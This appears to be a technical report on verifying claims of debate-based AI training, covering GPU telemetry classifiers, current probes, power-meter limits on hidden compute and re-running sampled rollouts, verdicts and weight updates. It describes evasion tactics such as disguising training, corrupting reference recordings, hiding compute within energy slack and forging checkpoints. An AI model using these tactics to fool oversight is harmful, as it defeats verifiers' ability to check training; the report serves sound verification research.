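Confirming that some chips were training would not show whether they were training on debates. When reinforcement learning updates a model's weights, it uses the same forward pass, backward pass and update step as fine-tuning or pre-training, so all three would normally get the same label.

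No one has shown how these classifiers respond to reinforcement learning either. Rahman and Tajdari mention no reinforcement learning, reward models, judges or debates in their paper's workload lists or appendices. Gargiulo and Kulp's electrical recordings include none of these, and neither do those from a related experiment in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). The table compares the AI workloads in these studies.

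| Source | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Supervised training and fine-tuning, with and without disguises | Text and image generation, image classification, speech recognition |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning of open models | Open models answering artificial and replayed requests |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Fine-tuning of 17 models, with and without disguises | Forward passes only, with no decoding |
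| Kimpson | One small model, with and without disguises | Prefill and decoding by one small model |
| *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* | None | Language models running beside the timing tests |
| sept-usc | None | Language models of different sizes |

One of the disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's tests mixes training with between 2 and 20 times as much inference, and it may be the closest of their tests to reinforcement learning. A classifier trained without examples of disguised workloads recognised only 52–60% of it, while one trained on other disguises recognised 87% on average. An honest developer whose chips alternate between rollouts and updates might produce similar readings. The comparison is loose, however, because a reinforcement-learning step can last many minutes, and most 30-second windows would then contain only one kind of work.

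In those windows, debate rollouts, judging, reward scoring and serving customers would all count as inference, because none of them changes the weights. These workloads differ in how much the model reads and writes, but so do customers' requests, which range from one-line questions to summaries of whole books. In the estimate for a million debates, generating the arguments and judging them took about 3,900 of the 7,200 chip-hours. Even a perfect classifier of training versus inference would give those 3,900 chip-hours the same label as ordinary customer traffic.

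A classifier might also mistake reward scoring for training. A reward model that only produces a score spends nearly all its time processing input, which can look like training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training job on an H100 to test whether the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic was enough to identify training. In 101 cases the ratio fell within the range for training, and some language models processing prompts matched training almost exactly. Their main classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

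Readings on the chip may not always be enough to tell training from prompt reading. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training, while the other did so for only 2.4%. Under the first classifier, a developer that ran a reward model over a large collection of old answers might appear to have done a lot of training, even if it had never used the scores.

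### What a finer classifier would need

Nobody has published an experiment that tries to distinguish debate training from other reinforcement learning by the hardware's physical activity, so what follows is reasoning about what one would need.

A classifier that identifies the source of reward would need labelled recordings of reinforcement learning with different sources of reward. The paired runs by Kenton and colleagues would be a hard test, because they differed in little besides a short critique. The classifier would have to distinguish such runs on systems absent from its training data. Otherwise, it might learn only to recognise an unusual timing pattern in one laboratory's debate software.

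The classifier would also have to look at longer periods. Rahman and Tajdari tested windows of up to two minutes, but even an hour of readings from the Cantonese project would cover only about eight steps for the smaller model and four for the larger. If the same chips did both inference and training, the readings should show a long stretch of inference and a short period of training in each step.

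If rollouts run on separate chips, the verifier would need synchronized readings from the whole system to detect the burst of traffic that carries new weights to those chips after each update. Chips serving customers don't need new weights every few minutes, so this traffic may be the best physical sign that inference is part of reinforcement learning. It would look the same, though, whether the reward came from a debate or a program.

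Measuring it would require more than the nine counters. Nvidia's data-centre monitoring software can report traffic on the direct links between GPUs, but copies between servers may also travel over the ordinary network. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted connections between chips could help a verifier establish which chips worked together. The verifier could then link a group of rollout chips to the trainer the developer named in its ledger.

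The timing of requests could help distinguish rollouts from serving customers. Wang and colleagues found that timing affected the shape of the power readings more than anything else they varied. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, chips went idle between them, and the range in which power normally varied grew from about 20 watts to 1,100. Reinforcement-learning software typically sends out a large batch of prompts together and waits for the answers, so its load should start high and fall as the shorter answers finish. Customers' requests start and finish at different times. But many other internal jobs also run in batches, including safety tests and the production of synthetic training data, so this pattern would rule out ordinary customer traffic more easily than identify debate.

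To recognise debate itself, a classifier would probably have to detect the order of the turns. A critic can't respond until the solution exists, and the judge has to wait for both the solution and the critique. If the software finished each stage for a whole batch before starting the next, there might be two bursts of writing followed by a burst of judging. Training without a critic would have only one burst of writing. Efficient software would blur this pattern by starting some debates before others had finished. Monitoring could also produce bursts much like a judge's.

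Better sensors wouldn't show which reward the developer used. A judge's verdict reaches the training software as a single number for each rollout. If the developer ran the judge but replaced its score with one from a simple program just before the update, the chips would do almost exactly the same work.

Physical readings also can't show that an update had any lasting effect. Kimpson included a training run that discarded every change to the weights, and the detector flagged every window of it, just as it did for runs that kept their changes.

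## Experiments that check workloads from electrical current and power

A verifier might prefer a sensor on the power cable, because a developer can forge the readings from its own chips. Researchers have used current and power measurements to recognise training on a single GPU, to check that a GPU runs only its declared work, and to estimate how much computing a given amount of electricity allows. Such measurements can refute a claim of debate training if the developer had too few chips or used too little energy, but they can't confirm it, because other work can use the same chips and energy.

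### A sensor outside the developer's control

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the changing current inside. The verifier can own the probe, and the developer's software can't alter its readings.

To get misleading readings from a probe, the developer has to run something that makes the chip draw the right current. Cheating this way is still possible, but imitating 1,000 hours of current takes 1,000 hours on a chip, whereas forging a file of readings takes almost no computing.

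The drawback is that someone needs physical access to install the probes, protect them from tampering and probably monitor them on site. A probe also gives only one signal, while the telemetry study by Rahman and Tajdari had nine. But it takes readings much more often, about 10 million a second in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment compared with one a second in the telemetry study.

### Recognising training from one GPU's current

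Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200. They recorded each of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 activities unrelated to AI, such as sorting, copying data and sitting idle.

Their software reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies. None depends on the absolute size of the current. A classifier then determined from these numbers whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether that work was training. It was right 97% of the time on language models that were not in its training data. The high sampling rate mattered little, since accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

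They then altered the training programs in four ways to make training look like inference, and made another 680 recordings. The table gives the detection rates, with ranges showing how they varied between models. The researchers measured the loss of speed on four of the models.

| Disguise | Recognised by a classifier that had met no disguises | Recognised after training on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
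|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the chip's work down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing in inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Low-rank adaptation mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

An extra rule raised the 48–88% in the last row to 98–100%. The rule detects the short, deep dip in current while the chip updates the weights. The dip remained visible even when the update took up only about 1% of the recording.

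For a debate claim, the dip matters more than the disguises, because a developer that wants credit for training has no reason to disguise it. If a developer claimed 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a verifier could look for about 1,000 periods of updating. Most five-second samples taken at random would miss the update, since rollouts took up about four-fifths of each step in the Cantonese project. The verifier would have to record continuously, and nobody has yet tried to count reinforcement-learning steps this way.

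### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson tested a signature check, a form of the signature matching described earlier. The check needs only recordings of the chip doing its declared work, not examples of training.

Kimpson attached a Rogowski probe to one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. All the AI workloads used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was writing text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on recordings of this work. This method splits the data at random many times and gives high scores to the windows that are easiest to separate from the rest. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a second set of declared recordings exceeded it.

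The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran the check continuously over a test day, on which short episodes of training interrupted the declared inference. It caught all 188 episodes that counted towards the results, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest of these episodes lasted about five seconds. The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip remains uncertain.

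These results depend on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the check flagged every window of prompt reading. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the verifier gets many false alarms and so knows that something is wrong.

If the reference recording is corrupted, the check can miss hidden training without any warning. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold. The threshold rose so far that the check missed all of the hidden run that most resembled declared work, and it raised no extra alarms on the declared work. A developer that secretly trained for a minute and a half during the half-hour reference recording could therefore keep the monitor from detecting some kinds of hidden training.

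The verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. Here the test would have given false reassurance, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the reference recordings and use test workloads that closely resemble the declared work. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using short references from one day flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days.

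### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means that the chip did something other than the declared work, but not necessarily training. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That work also scored in the same range as training, so the scores couldn't be used to distinguish the two. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

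An alarm also does not show that a model learned anything. The run that discarded every weight update set off the check just as ordinary training did, because the current depends on the chip's calculations, not on what happens to the results. A verifier would still need checkpoints to show that the training had changed the released model.

### Why silence would be weak evidence of debate

To use a signature check on a debate claim, the verifier would record a witnessed debate run and then monitor the chips during the rest of training. A lack of alarms would favor the developer, since it would suggest that the chips had kept doing the same kind of work.

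Reinforcement learning includes writing text, reading prompts, waiting and updating weights, so a reference that contains all four leaves hardly any AI work for a five-second check to flag. In Kimpson's tests with corrupted references, software that learned from recordings containing 7% training flagged none of a full fine-tuning run from another day. A debate reference would contain training legitimately, but the effect would probably be the same. Ordinary fine-tuning, or even serving customers, could then pass as debate.

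As with the classifiers, windows long enough to cover whole training steps might do better. If rollouts and updates ran on separate chips, the verifier could also keep a separate reference for each group of chips and at least check that each group was doing its own kind of work.

The verifier would also have to know which training method was running during the reference session. If the developer ran ordinary reinforcement learning and called it debate, later ordinary reinforcement learning would match the reference. Someone would need to read the reward code and transcripts from that session, so the electrical check can't replace a software audit.

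### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

Every operation takes energy, so a power meter might seem better suited to measuring the amount of work than the kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much undeclared computing a developer could run without drawing a suspicious amount of power. The answer depends on how much the energy per operation can vary.

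The total energy $E$ used over some period has three parts:

$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

Here $C_d$ is the number of declared operations, $C_h$ is the number of hidden operations, and $r_d$ and $r_h$ are the energy each kind takes per operation. The overhead $E_0$ is the energy the chip uses when it isn't computing.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of differences in number format. Within 16-bit arithmetic alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying numbers that make more of the circuit switch.

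A verifier who knows only the total has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, including honest work at its most expensive:

$$E \le r_{d,\max} C_d + E_{0,\max}$$

A cheating developer can do the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Putting these choices into the two formulas gives

$$C_h \le \frac{(r_{d,\max} - r_{d,\min})\,C_d + (E_{0,\max} - E_{0,\min})}{r_{h,\min}}$$

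The cheapest hidden operations in the experiments took 0.51 picojoules each, and the overhead varied by 41.2 watts. Let $x$ be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work needs. With the A100's 16-bit peak of $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the limit on hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, is

$$\frac{C_h}{C_{\max}} \le 2.14x + 0.26$$

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that remains. It can use an 8-bit format, which runs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit format, so

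$$\frac{C_h}{C_{\max}} \le 2(1 - x)$$

More declared work can conceal more hidden work but leaves less time for it. The two limits meet when the declared work takes 42% of the chip's capacity. At that point, the hidden work could be as much as 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses a faster format.

That worst case combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and a real program may not be able to achieve all three at once. To test what is achievable, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs with matching energy use. One run did only declared work, on numbers that take more energy to process. The other did the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. The largest hidden load that passed the energy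 test was 0.41 of declared capacity, so the true maximum on this hardware lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information lowers the upper limit:

| What the verifier knows, with each row added to those above | Most hidden work, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Power and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Clock speed, location of the data, and the energy the declared work takes when re-run | 0.34 |
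| Hidden work is no cheaper per operation than two transformer workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The lower rows require the verifier to check the clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues say no current method allows. Without that check, they say, re-running the work would leave the limit at about 1. The 0.34 figure also relies on an assumption about how closely energy use on the verifier's hardware matches that on the developer's.

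Even a share of 0.059, if it applied to the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, would let the developer hide the equivalent of about 425,000 chip-hours at peak speed in a month. The million debates would take about 1,400 chip-hours at peak speed. A developer that had trained on debates could therefore hide further training that undid their effect.

These figures can't serve as evidence that the debates took place, because their derivation assumes that the declared work ran. Kimpson and colleagues say that a power meter cannot confirm this by itself. The assumption is reasonable when the concern is extra work, but checking a debate claim requires establishing whether the declared work ran.

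### Refuting a claim with numbers

The same energy budget gives a test that doesn't assume the declared work ran. If it did, the chips must have used at least

$$E_{\min} = r_{\min} C + P_{\text{idle}}\,t$$

where $C$ is the number of operations claimed, $r_{\min}$ is the least energy that an operation can add, $P_{\text{idle}}$ is the lowest idle power of a chip, and $t$ is the total time for which the chips were switched on. A reading below this minimum refutes the claim.

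Suppose a developer says it ran the million debates from the earlier estimate on 100 A100s in one week, using 16-bit arithmetic. The work requires about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Suppose also that the chips stayed on all week and the verifier had its own meter on them.

The work would take at least 4,450 chip-hours at the A100's peak rate. The cluster supplied 16,800, so the claim passes the capacity check. If the developer had rented only 20 chips, the cluster would have supplied 3,360 chip-hours, and the invoice alone would have been enough to refute the claim.

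**Energy.** The cheapest 16-bit operations in the A100 experiments added 0.76 picojoules each, and idle power was at least 59.8 watts. The minimum is therefore

$$5 \times 10^{21} \times 0.76 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{J} \approx 1{,}060\ \text{kWh for the operations}$$

$$16{,}800\ \text{h} \times 59.8\ \text{W} \approx 1{,}000\ \text{kWh for idle power}$$

or about 2,060 kWh in all. If the meter recorded only 1,300 kWh, about 300 kWh was left for computing, which is enough for 28% of the claimed operations.

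The verifier should leave some margin, because Kimpson and colleagues couldn't vary the clock speed in their experiments. They estimate that the voltage changes that accompany a change in clock speed could alter the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the energy for the operations by that factor lowers the minimum to about 1,700 kWh, which is still well above the reading, so the developer can't have done what it said.

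A reading of 3,000 kWh would fit the claim, but it would also fit a week of answering customers' questions or of training with a different reward.

### Real runs use far more than the minimum

The minimum is also easy to exceed. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 96,561 GPU-hours, mostly on Nvidia H100s generating rollouts, and used an estimated 98,464 kWh, including servers and cooling. That estimate is the chips' measured energy multiplied by 2.088, so the chips themselves used about 47,000 kWh.

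The software that updated the weights processed about 18.7 billion tokens. Generating those tokens and training on them needed about $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, by the same method as the earlier estimate for the million debates. That is almost the same amount of compute as the debates needed, but the work took 13 times as many chip-hours as estimated for them, because the chips averaged only about 1.4% of their peak rate.

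The energy minimum must be set for the type of chip used. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per operation for H100-class chips and counts the energy for moving data separately. At that rate, the arithmetic in the Olmo run would take about 690 kWh, and the chips used 68 times as much. A developer could therefore skip nine-tenths of such a run and still use several times the energy required for the full run's arithmetic.

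A verifier could apply a stricter test by comparing the reading with the energy that similar work normally takes. In the Olmo run, generating rollouts took 87% of the energy, or about 8 joules per token used in training. If a developer claimed a similar run on similar chips but used only a tenth of that energy, the claim would be very doubtful, though not physically impossible.

It is hard to judge how far below normal an honest developer's energy use might be. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, lowered the clock speeds of H100s during reinforcement learning. In the best case, this reduced energy per training token by 28% and slowed training by less than 0.4%. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that two widely used serving programs needed 25–40% less energy per token than a third. If both savings applied in full, an honest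 developer might use only 43% of the energy the verifier expected.

Calibration could narrow this margin. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, estimate the energy to generate one token as

$$e \approx c + \alpha\frac{M}{B} + \beta K L + P\tau$$

The chip reads the model's $M$ bytes of weights once for every $B$ answers it is writing together. Each answer has its own context of $L$ tokens, of $K$ bytes each. The average time per token is $\tau$. The remaining symbols are coefficients that Niu and colleagues fit separately for each model and hardware set-up. They tested the formula on 374 further runs, and its estimates were within 3.73% of the average measurement for each group of settings.

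A verifier could watch a developer run a small batch of debates, fit the formula's coefficients and predict the energy for generating the rest. If the measured energy fell 20% short of the prediction, that might be worth investigating. The prediction would need the number of answers generated at once, the lengths of the texts and the time taken, and most of that information would come from the developer's own logs. The formula also leaves out prompt reading and weight updates. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the models had been arguing, since ordinary answers produced under the same conditions would use the same energy.

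### From one GPU to a data centre

Both studies that recognised workloads from current used a single H200, and Kimpson's used only one small model. The hidden-compute figures come from individual A100s. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s and got results within 2–3%, but they haven't tested other types of chip or extended the limit to a whole facility. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. That is fine in a laboratory, but a verifier would need an outside meter, which would have its own errors.

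The Rogowski probe can't measure total energy because it responds only to changes in current and doesn't measure voltage. In Kimpson's set-up, it also missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board. A verifier who wanted to check both the kind of work and the amount of energy would need two instruments.

In a data centre, putting one meter on a rack of servers or the whole building would be more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this arrangement. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes their total power rise and fall in a rhythm. The paper's software follows this rhythm even if it gradually speeds up or slows down.

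In simulations where nobody tried to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration was effective. Its strongest form escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring caught 87% of the runs. In a small real training experiment, the two most effective versions of this method needed 93% and 267% more compute to reach the same result. The simulations didn't include a battery large enough to smooth out the power completely.

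Other workloads can produce the same rhythm as training. The researchers simulated five of them, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and training steps whose updates the software discarded. Their classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. Kimpson and colleagues exclude deliberate decoys from their analysis because a developer that is hiding training gains nothing by imitating it. However, a developer that claims training it never did has a reason to imitate it.

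Reinforcement learning may not produce a clear rhythm. In the Olmo run, the chips that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts and drew 130–220 watts, while the chips generating the rollouts drew about 600 watts. Any training rhythm would therefore appear in bursts, on the chips that used the least power.

The energy test also has the problem of scale described earlier. Even if a million debates ran as inefficiently as Olmo's post-training, they would use only about 0.13% of the energy that 100,000 such chips use in a month. The verifier would need to meter the chips the developer says it used, and start metering before training began.

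## Re-running samples of the claimed work

Re-running some of the declared work can show where a reward came from, which readings from chips and power cables can't. A verifier picks a random sample of the work, runs it again on computers it trusts and compares the results with the developer's records. For a debate claim, the sample would include the arguments, the verdicts and the changes to the weights, so re-running it can test all four parts of the claim.

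Matching results are weak evidence unless the record has two properties, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls faithfulness and uniqueness. A record is faithful if the declared work produces the recorded result. It is unique if the developer couldn't feasibly have found different work that leads to the same final weights. Suppose a developer used ordinary reinforcement learning and then made up a record of training on debates. If training on those debates doesn't reproduce the recorded checkpoints, the record is unfaithful. If the developer constructed debates that do lead to the finished model, every re-run would succeed, so the verifier would need a reason other than the re-runs to think such a construction infeasible.

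### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a company to prove that it trained a model that someone else claims to own. During training, the company saves the weights every $k$ steps and records which data it used in between. A verifier then repeats some of these intervals. Rounding and other small sources of randomness prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any result within a distance $\delta$ of the saved weights. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training.

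Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, disputed this later the same year. They fabricated checkpoints so close together that the gap between neighbours fell within the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that on one image-recognition task this attack worked only with lenient settings (an interval of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%) and failed when both were ten times stricter. But they also found attacks that needed less compute and worked across settings. Some exploited the tolerance, and others exploited the choice of what to check. Jia and colleagues had suggested re-running the largest weight changes, so a forger could predict what the verifier would check. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training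 behaves.

Two papers from 2023 extended the idea to enforcing rules on large-scale training. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and that the developer produce a training record that accounts for each snapshot. This ties the record to particular chips, if the developer can't alter their firmware. Choi and colleagues then proposed proof-of-training-data, which should withstand a forger willing to spend more on the forgery than the training cost. That stricter standard suits a claim to have trained with debate, because a developer might value a reputation for careful oversight more than saving chip-hours.

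### Steps in checking a debate run

Research since 2023 has mostly improved one part of the process, checking model-generated text. A full check of a debate run would have six steps.

| Step | What it shows if it succeeds | Part of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer commits to model versions, prompts, random seeds, transcripts and rewards | Nothing yet, but later changes become detectable | None by itself |
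| The verifier draws a random sample | Results for the sample extend to the whole record | Amount |
| The verifier regenerates the sampled text or checks it in one pass | The declared model wrote the arguments | Amount, kind of work |
| The verifier recomputes the judge's scores | The rewards came from a judge that read both sides | Method |
| The verifier re-runs weight updates between saved checkpoints | The debates and their rewards changed the weights | Effect |
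| The verifier follows the checkpoints to the released model | The changes are part of the model's history | Effect |

The debates affect the model only through the weight updates. A developer could run a million genuine debates and store the transcripts, but train the model on a program's scores instead of the debate verdicts. The transcripts and verdicts would pass every check, and only re-running the weight updates would reveal the substitution.

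### Committing to the records

At each training step, the developer would send the verifier digital fingerprints of the weights, prompts, seeds, reward code, transcripts and rewards. The developer could keep the files until the verifier asked for some of them. The fingerprints have to arrive during training because even honest researchers lose evidence. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in games, lists some details of its early runs as unavailable because the original records are lost. A settings file specified ten training steps, but that doesn't prove the software completed them, and later runs can't replace the missing records.

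Keeping every version of the weights takes much less storage if the developer saves only the differences between versions. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights stay the same from one reinforcement-learning step to the next, because most updates are too small to change the rounded values. Storing only the differences took about 1/79 of the space of the full weights. At that ratio, 1,000 versions of a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2.5 terabytes instead of 200.

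### How many debates to check

If a fraction $f$ of the records is false and the verifier checks $n$ at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

This assumes that a false record always fails the check.

| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
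| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of debates or the size of the cluster. This is a great advantage over compute accounting, where a million short debates use less compute than the uncertainty about everything else. If 299 randomly chosen debates out of a million all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that at least 990,000 of the records are genuine, and a claim about debates needs this kind of lower limit.

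The checks also take little compute. In the earlier estimate, each debate had 6,000 generated tokens, so 299 debates contain about 1.8 million. Processing them once with a 100-billion-parameter model takes $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, or 20 minutes of one chip's time at 30% utilisation, though several chips would be needed to hold the model in memory. Recomputing the verdicts with the smaller judge adds about ten minutes, even at 10% utilisation.

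False alarms are a bigger problem than the compute needed for re-running. If honest records failed 1% of the time, 299 checks of an honest run would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A single failure would be strong evidence only if the false-alarm rate were closer to 0.01%, which gives a 3% chance of a failure in 299 checks. Otherwise, the verifier should expect a few failures and investigate each one.

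### Checking the debaters' text

A verifier who already has the text can run the model over all of it at once. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check text much faster than the model wrote it. After every 32 tokens the model generates, the developer's software records the 128 largest numbers in the model's final layer, since rounding disturbs large numbers least, and compresses them to 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the numbers in one pass and compares them with the record.

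In tests on several open models, the method detected every change of model, every altered prompt and every switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. It raised no false alarms, even when the developer and the verifier used different chips. The records for a million debates of 6,000 tokens each would take up about 48 gigabytes.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts generated by volunteers' machines. The team had no reason to trust these machines, so it used TOPLOC to check their rollouts. Recording the data needed for the checks slowed generation by about 1%. Checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation and usually finished within a minute, partly because the validators checked only random subsets. The system expelled any machine that submitted a file that failed.

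The validators also tested for particular ways of cheating. A formula based on each machine's address and the training step determined its prompts, so the machine couldn't pick easy ones. An answer could end early only where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.

INTELLECT-2 shows that checking rollouts is practical during real training. Its problem was easier than checking a debate claim, however, because the team ran the weight updates on its own trusted machines. The verifier of a debate claim has to assume that whoever runs the updates might cheat.

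TOPLOC also leaves open the possibility that a developer had a cheaper model write the text and then ran the declared model over it once to produce matching records. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that such records prove only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. INTELLECT-2's validators looked for an unusual number of tokens to which the declared model assigned very low probability, since text written by a different model would tend to contain them.

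Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the output more directly by using the random seed. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and work out which token the declared model should have picked. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three candidates.

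The method distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It detected a wrong seed within 100–500 tokens and subtler changes within about 1,000–5,000. A single 6,000-token debate might therefore be long enough to check on its own. The seeds are the only extra data the developer has to record.

Checks like these also establish a minimum amount of compute, because the developer has to run the declared model over every token to produce text that passes. An energy reading gives a minimum too, but any work can use that energy, while only the declared model, or something extremely close to it, can easily produce this text.

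Ong and colleagues say that slight updates to a fine-tuned model are much harder to detect than a change of model. Very few 16-bit weights change at each step, so the verifier may not be able to tell whether version 400 or version 401 wrote an argument. That hardly affects the claim about how much work was done, but it leaves some doubt about when the debate took place.

Software that speeds up generation can also complicate the check. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested their method with speculative decoding, in which software drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. RhymeRL, which drafts new answers from old ones, does something similar. Karvonen and colleagues propose a modified check for one version of speculative decoding, but an honest developer using such software would have to record more than a seed.

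### Checking the verdicts

A judge with fixed weights is easier to check than the debaters, because one saved copy is enough for the whole run. The verifier runs the judge on the recorded solution and critique, using the recorded seeds, and compares its votes with the recorded ones. The verifier should also confirm that the judge's original input contained both sides of the argument.

The seeds matter a lot here too. Suppose a judge votes for Alice 75% of the time on some debate, and the reward is the average of eight votes. If the verifier re-ran the votes with different seeds, its result would typically differ from an honest developer's by about 0.2, so it could tell little about any one debate. Over 300 debates, the random differences would average out to about 0.01. The verifier could then still detect that the developer had raised all the rewards by 0.05, but not that it had falsified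 a handful.

The verifier cannot do any of this if the judge ran on another company's service, as in the Cantonese project, and that company keeps the weights private. It would then have to ask the company to re-run the sample or confirm the requests from the company's logs.

### Re-running the weight updates

To repeat an update, the verifier needs every transcript and reward in the batch, including those outside its sample. Besides the model's weights, it needs the state of the optimizer. Most developers use Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight. The slower one commonly has a half-life of about 700 steps, so an update depends on a long stretch of earlier training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes continuing reinforcement-learning runs from exact midpoints by also restoring the step count and learning-rate schedule, and giving every continuation the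 same order of training data.

Choi and colleagues measure the error of a re-run relative to how far the weights moved:

$$e_i=\frac{\lVert \hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the developer's checkpoints before and after the interval, and $\hat W_i$ is the checkpoint the verifier gets by re-running it. Dividing by the movement is essential in reinforcement learning. If a verifier instead counted matching 16-bit weights, a developer that had done no training would score about 99% on a single step. With the division, a perfect match gives 0, a checkpoint that never moved gives 2, and an unrelated update of the same size gives about 1.4, because two random directions among billions of weights are nearly at right angles.

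The hardest case is one where the developer trained on a program's scores but recorded the judge's. The two sets of scores would agree on most answers, so the updates would point in similar directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between two updates of equal size, the relative error is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$, or about 0.45 when the cosine is 0.9. The verifier would need a tolerance well below this, and would have to run an interval twice to find out how closely honest re-runs of the same training match.

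Storage limits how far the verifier can reduce the compute needed to re-run samples. A full-precision copy of the weights and Adam's two averages takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. The table covers a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps in which a tenth of the updates are false and are packed into as few intervals as possible.

| Full state saved | Storage | Intervals to re-run for a 95% chance of finding a false one | Chip-hours, out of 3,300 for all updates |
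|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,200 TB | 29 of 1,000 | 96 |
| Every 5 steps | 240 TB | 27 of 200 | 450 |
| Every 50 steps | 24 TB | 16 of 20 | 2,600 |

If a developer saves the full training state only every 50 steps, the verifier has to repeat most of the updates. Longer intervals between saves also let small numerical differences build up, so the verifier must accept a larger error.

Choi and colleagues offer a cheaper test that can cover every interval. Models remember recent training text slightly better than other text, and the effect is strongest at the first checkpoint after the model sees it. For a piece of text $d$ and weights $W$, they define memorisation as

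$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen text}-\text{loss on } d$$

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If a developer invented a checkpoint, the jump in memorisation should be missing.

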